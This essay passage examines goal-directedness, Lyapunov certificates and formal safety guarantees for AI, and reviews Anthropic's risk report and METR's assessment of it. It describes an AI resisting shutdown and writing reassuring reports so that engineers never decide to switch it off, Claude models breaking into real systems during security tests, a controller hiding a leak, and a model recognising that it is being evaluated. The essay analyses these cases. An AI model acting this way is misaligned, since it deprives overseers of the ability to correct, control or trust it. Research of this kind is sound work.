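A *Lyapunov function*, usually written *V*, gives every state a number. The number is lowest in the target set and falls at every step that the system takes outside it. Now choose a number *c* and take all the states where *V* is less than *c*, which form a *sublevel set*. If *V* falls at all of these states outside the target, a system that starts in the sublevel set can't leave it before reaching the target, because *V* would have to go up. *V* keeps falling until the system gets there. (It has to fall by at least some fixed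 amount each time, or it could creep down from 2 towards 1 in ever smaller steps and never go any lower.)

The analyst only has to check a single step from each state, rather than follow the system from start to finish, and the result covers every starting point in the sublevel set. It also covers perturbations that leave *V* below *c* and eventually stop, because they can only delay the system.

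Flint's square-root program is simple enough to certify by hand. Each update multiplies the estimate *x* by 1.008 − 0.004*x*², and the target is √2, or about 1.41. An obvious choice for *V* is the distance between the estimate and √2, which falls at every step for estimates between 0 and 15.87. But this *V* certifies only the estimates between 0 and 2.83, because its sublevel sets extend equally far on both sides of √2 and must stop at 0 on the left.

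A better choice is how many times too large or too small the estimate is. The estimates 2.83 and 0.71 both score 2, because one is double √2 and the other is half of it. For an estimate above √2, the score falls if the old estimate times the new one is more than 2, that is, if

*x*²(1.008 − 0.004*x*²) > 2.

This is true whenever *x*² is between 2 and 250. An estimate below √2 moves up without overshooting, so its score falls too. The upper limit on *x* is √250, or 15.81, which scores 11.18. An estimate of 0.126 is too small by the same factor. This *V* therefore certifies every estimate between 0.126 and 15.81, a range more than five times as wide as the first one.

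Neither certificate covers a starting estimate of −20, although the program reaches √2 from there. A certificate gives a minimum size for the basin, and a poor choice of *V* can make that minimum very small.

### What researchers have certified so far

For a neural network controller, researchers often train a second network to serve as *V*. They train it on only a sample of states, so *V* might rise at states outside the sample. As *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains, researchers must then prove that the conditions hold throughout the region. Some earlier methods could not prove this for states very close to the target.

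*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a proof for a controller that holds an iron ball in mid-air. Three numbers describe the ball's state. The automatic solver dReal confirmed that the conditions held everywhere in the chosen region. As with the square-root program, *V* fell at many states outside the certified set, so the controller probably works from more starting points than the proof covers.

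*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both include a slightly larger problem, in which a drone moves only in a vertical plane. Six numbers describe the drone: two for its position, one for its tilt, and three for how fast these are changing. The competing programs have to verify the controller's stability in randomly chosen bands of states, each lying between two values of *V*.

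The number of variables matters because many methods divide the region into boxes and check each one. With ten divisions per variable, three variables give a thousand boxes, six give a million and thirty give 10³⁰. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification the main challenge in this field. Methods that need little computation often give bounds too loose to be useful on large regions, while more exact solvers don't scale to large problems. The paper's method uses limits on how sharply the network can curve, so it can check larger boxes. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) builds part of the proof into the structure of the network, so there is less to check. It also enlarges the certified region after training, but leaves systems with more variables to future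 work.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) mentions another kind of certificate, *barrier functions*, which prove that a system never leaves a safe set. An outcome guarantee needs this kind of proof. The paper itself uses a different certificate, *contraction*, which proves that any two trajectories get closer together and is useful when a controller has to follow a moving target.

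All of these systems are tiny compared with a language model that runs a reservoir. The state would include everything in the model's memory, the files it can edit, the weather and the people it talks to. Dalrymple and colleagues think that AI systems could do much of the proof-writing, which would help with a system this large. But somebody would first have to describe how the people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of things each person might do and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. The range couldn't include an engineer blowing up the dam, since no controller could keep the water in after that.

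Guarantees about narrow parts of a system are more realistic. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI hardware that provably stops working after a set time. These guarantees are about outcomes, and they hold whatever the AI system's goals are.

### Shah's restatement and the problem of shutdown

Flint's vocabulary can also clarify arguments about AI risk that nobody can yet turn into proofs. In a comment on *The ground of optimization*, Shah defines a *task* as an environment together with a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target. Its intelligence is more general if it can solve more tasks, solve more varied tasks, and solve them quickly and robustly.

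Shah then restates the case for worrying about AI. People will use increasingly general systems for economically useful tasks. These systems will withstand more and more perturbations, possibly including attempts to turn them off. If such a system's task isn't the one people wanted, they may be unable to stop it. The argument doesn't assume any desire to survive. For the reservoir controller, being switched off is another disturbance that could let the water level drop, like a drought or a stuck gate.

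Shah admits that the definition of an optimizing AI is too broad, since an accounting program and its user together form an optimizing system for correct accounts. Shah suggests requiring the system to reach its target whatever people do. This excludes the accounting program, which is useless without a cooperative user. But nobody can correct a system that reaches a fixed target whatever people do.

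One way around this is to make correction part of the target. The engineers could require that whenever they decide to switch the system off, it is off within a minute. A system that disabled its off switch would fail this requirement. But a system could meet it by sending such reassuring reports that the engineers never decided to switch it off. They can't forbid the system to influence their decision, because even an honest report influences that decision. They want to forbid reports written to keep the system running, but whether a report was written for that purpose depends on what the system is trying to do.

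Dalrymple and colleagues describe a goal-based approach to correction called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. The AI and a human share a reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The AI therefore has a reason to listen, because what the human says and does is evidence about the reward. A proof that a system behaves this way would partly support a guarantee that it accepts correction. However, the proof would require assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects what they want, and the AI loses this reason to listen once it is sure that it knows the reward.

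Shah found no good way to express *intent alignment* in Flint's framework. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term, which means that an AI system is trying to do what its operator wants. Flint's framework deliberately leaves out the notion of trying, which Shah considers a disadvantage. Shah could express only the weaker claim that the AI and its user together form an optimizing system for what the user wants.

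Flint made a similar proposal in reply. He starts with a person who is trying to get something done and presumably already forms an optimizing system with their surroundings. An AI is aligned if adding it leaves the target set unchanged and affects only how quickly or robustly the system reaches it. An AI with good intentions might then be one that succeeds in a wide range of benign environments but can fail after unlikely mistakes. Flint agreed that this doesn't capture Christiano's idea, which he took to involve looking inside the AI to understand its goals.

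An advantage of Flint's proposal is that nobody needs to write down what the person wants, because the person's own target set is the standard. But it works only if people already get what they want fairly reliably. The town most needs help if it has never managed to keep its reservoir full, but in that case there is no such target set for the AI to preserve.

### What the predictive definition offers

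When the water drops below 2 metres, the engineer on duty can replace the sensor if the system misread it, but she should take the system offline if it lowered the water to hide a leak. The water level is the same in both cases, so she has to work out what the system believed and wanted before choosing a response.

AI companies also explain failures in these terms. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness could be described in dynamical terms, as convergence on the task's target regardless of the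 damage along the way. Motivated reasoning seems hard to describe that way, because it is a fault in how a system forms its beliefs.

The predictive definition also applies to systems whose dynamics nobody can write down. Højmark and colleagues had no equations for o3, but they could still test whether changing its beliefs about its grader changed whether it kept a promise.

Bellot and colleagues point out that being able to rule out all of an AI system's unsafe decisions in a new environment would be an important safety guarantee. They give strict conditions for ruling out any decision, and they also prove that nobody can tell from behaviour alone how harmful a system thinks its decisions are. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would take a very detailed model of the world, since advice can do harm in so many ways. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that the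 chatbot never give advice that it *believes* to be harmful. Verifying this would take a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes, and Bellot and colleagues' proof shows that observing its behaviour isn't enough.

Researchers would have to look inside the model instead. The probe of GPT-OSS-20B could usually locate the goal square to within two squares, but a belief about whether advice is harmful is much more complicated than a belief about where a square is.

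### Whether a guarantee needs an observer-independent definition

Someone might argue that only the dynamical definition could support a guarantee, for these reasons:

1. A guarantee must not depend on who checks it.
2. Under the predictive definition, whether a system has a goal depends on the observer.
3. Under the dynamical definition, it does not.

A guarantee can rest on assumptions as long as every engineer can see what they are, though it shouldn't change when a different engineer reads it. Dalrymple and colleagues build assumptions into their definition of a guarantee. Such a guarantee needs a *world model*, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

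Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is their reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Developers who rely on testing assume that the future will resemble the tests, which might turn out to be false. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without an accident, and then other drivers might get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

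They also reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in 10,000, this bound is about 90% over a thousand steps but only 37% over ten thousand. A system can also monitor its assumptions while it runs and switch to a simpler backup when one fails.

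Their remaining reply is less convincing. They argue that an AI system would have to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. But a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, and it can choose one that avoids whatever it can't predict, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. Even if the system had an accurate world model, people might not be able to read it.

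The claim that predictive verdicts depend on the observer is true of the agent-or-device classifier, but much less true of MEG.

The claim about the dynamical definition is false, because an analyst has to choose the boundary, the variables, the perturbations and the time limit. Even a certificate holds only for a particular description of the system. Using the distance from √2 as *V* certifies every estimate between 0 and 2.83, including 0.000000001, but the real program stops immediately when started from 0.000000001 and returns that same estimate. The proof is correct for the update formula, which leaves out the stopping rule. In the drone competition, a small neural network approximates the drone's physics, so a successful proof strictly applies only to the approximation.

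So the argument fails, but some of the assumptions are easier to check than others. An engineer can fly the drone and compare its path with the one that the imitation predicts. Someone who runs the square-root program from 0.000000001 will see the wrong answer. But an engineer can rule out the opposite goal only by assuming that the system is trying to get what it wants, and no behaviour could refute that assumption. This matters a great deal for an intended-goal guarantee, but not for an outcome guarantee, since the same actions produce the same water level whichever goal the system has.

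### What METR's reviewers relied on

Developers of the most capable AI systems don't currently offer proofs of either kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by making a series of claims:

- Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
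- The expected harm from misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
- If a model is misaligned, safeguards such as monitoring are likely to prevent a catastrophe in most cases.

The claims about unnoticed misalignment are close to missing-goal guarantees, but they are judgments of likelihood rather than proofs. They are based partly on experience with earlier models and with models that Anthropic deliberately trained in adversarial ways. The claim about safeguards is closer to an outcome guarantee. The claim about capabilities concerns what the models could do if they tried, not what goals they have.

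Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

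The claim that persuaded these reviewers doesn't depend on either definition of goal-directedness. If a system can't cause a catastrophe, it won't cause one, whatever its goals are and whatever it converges on. But this reason holds only until the models become more capable. After that, anyone who still thought the risk was low would have to rely on the safeguards or on claims about the models' goals, which Jurkovic and colleagues found less convincing.

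METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in March about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. It also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence resembles a basin stability estimate and has the same weakness, because it covers only the kinds of situation that came up in those weeks.

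The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't usually make structured claims that others can cleanly verify or refute. Anthropic's report numbers its claims, but almost no single piece of evidence could refute a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely". By contrast, a single state where *V* rises would refute a Lyapunov certificate. Developers could make more claims this easy to refute by keeping them narrow, for instance by promising that a reservoir controller can't alter the readings sent to inspectors.
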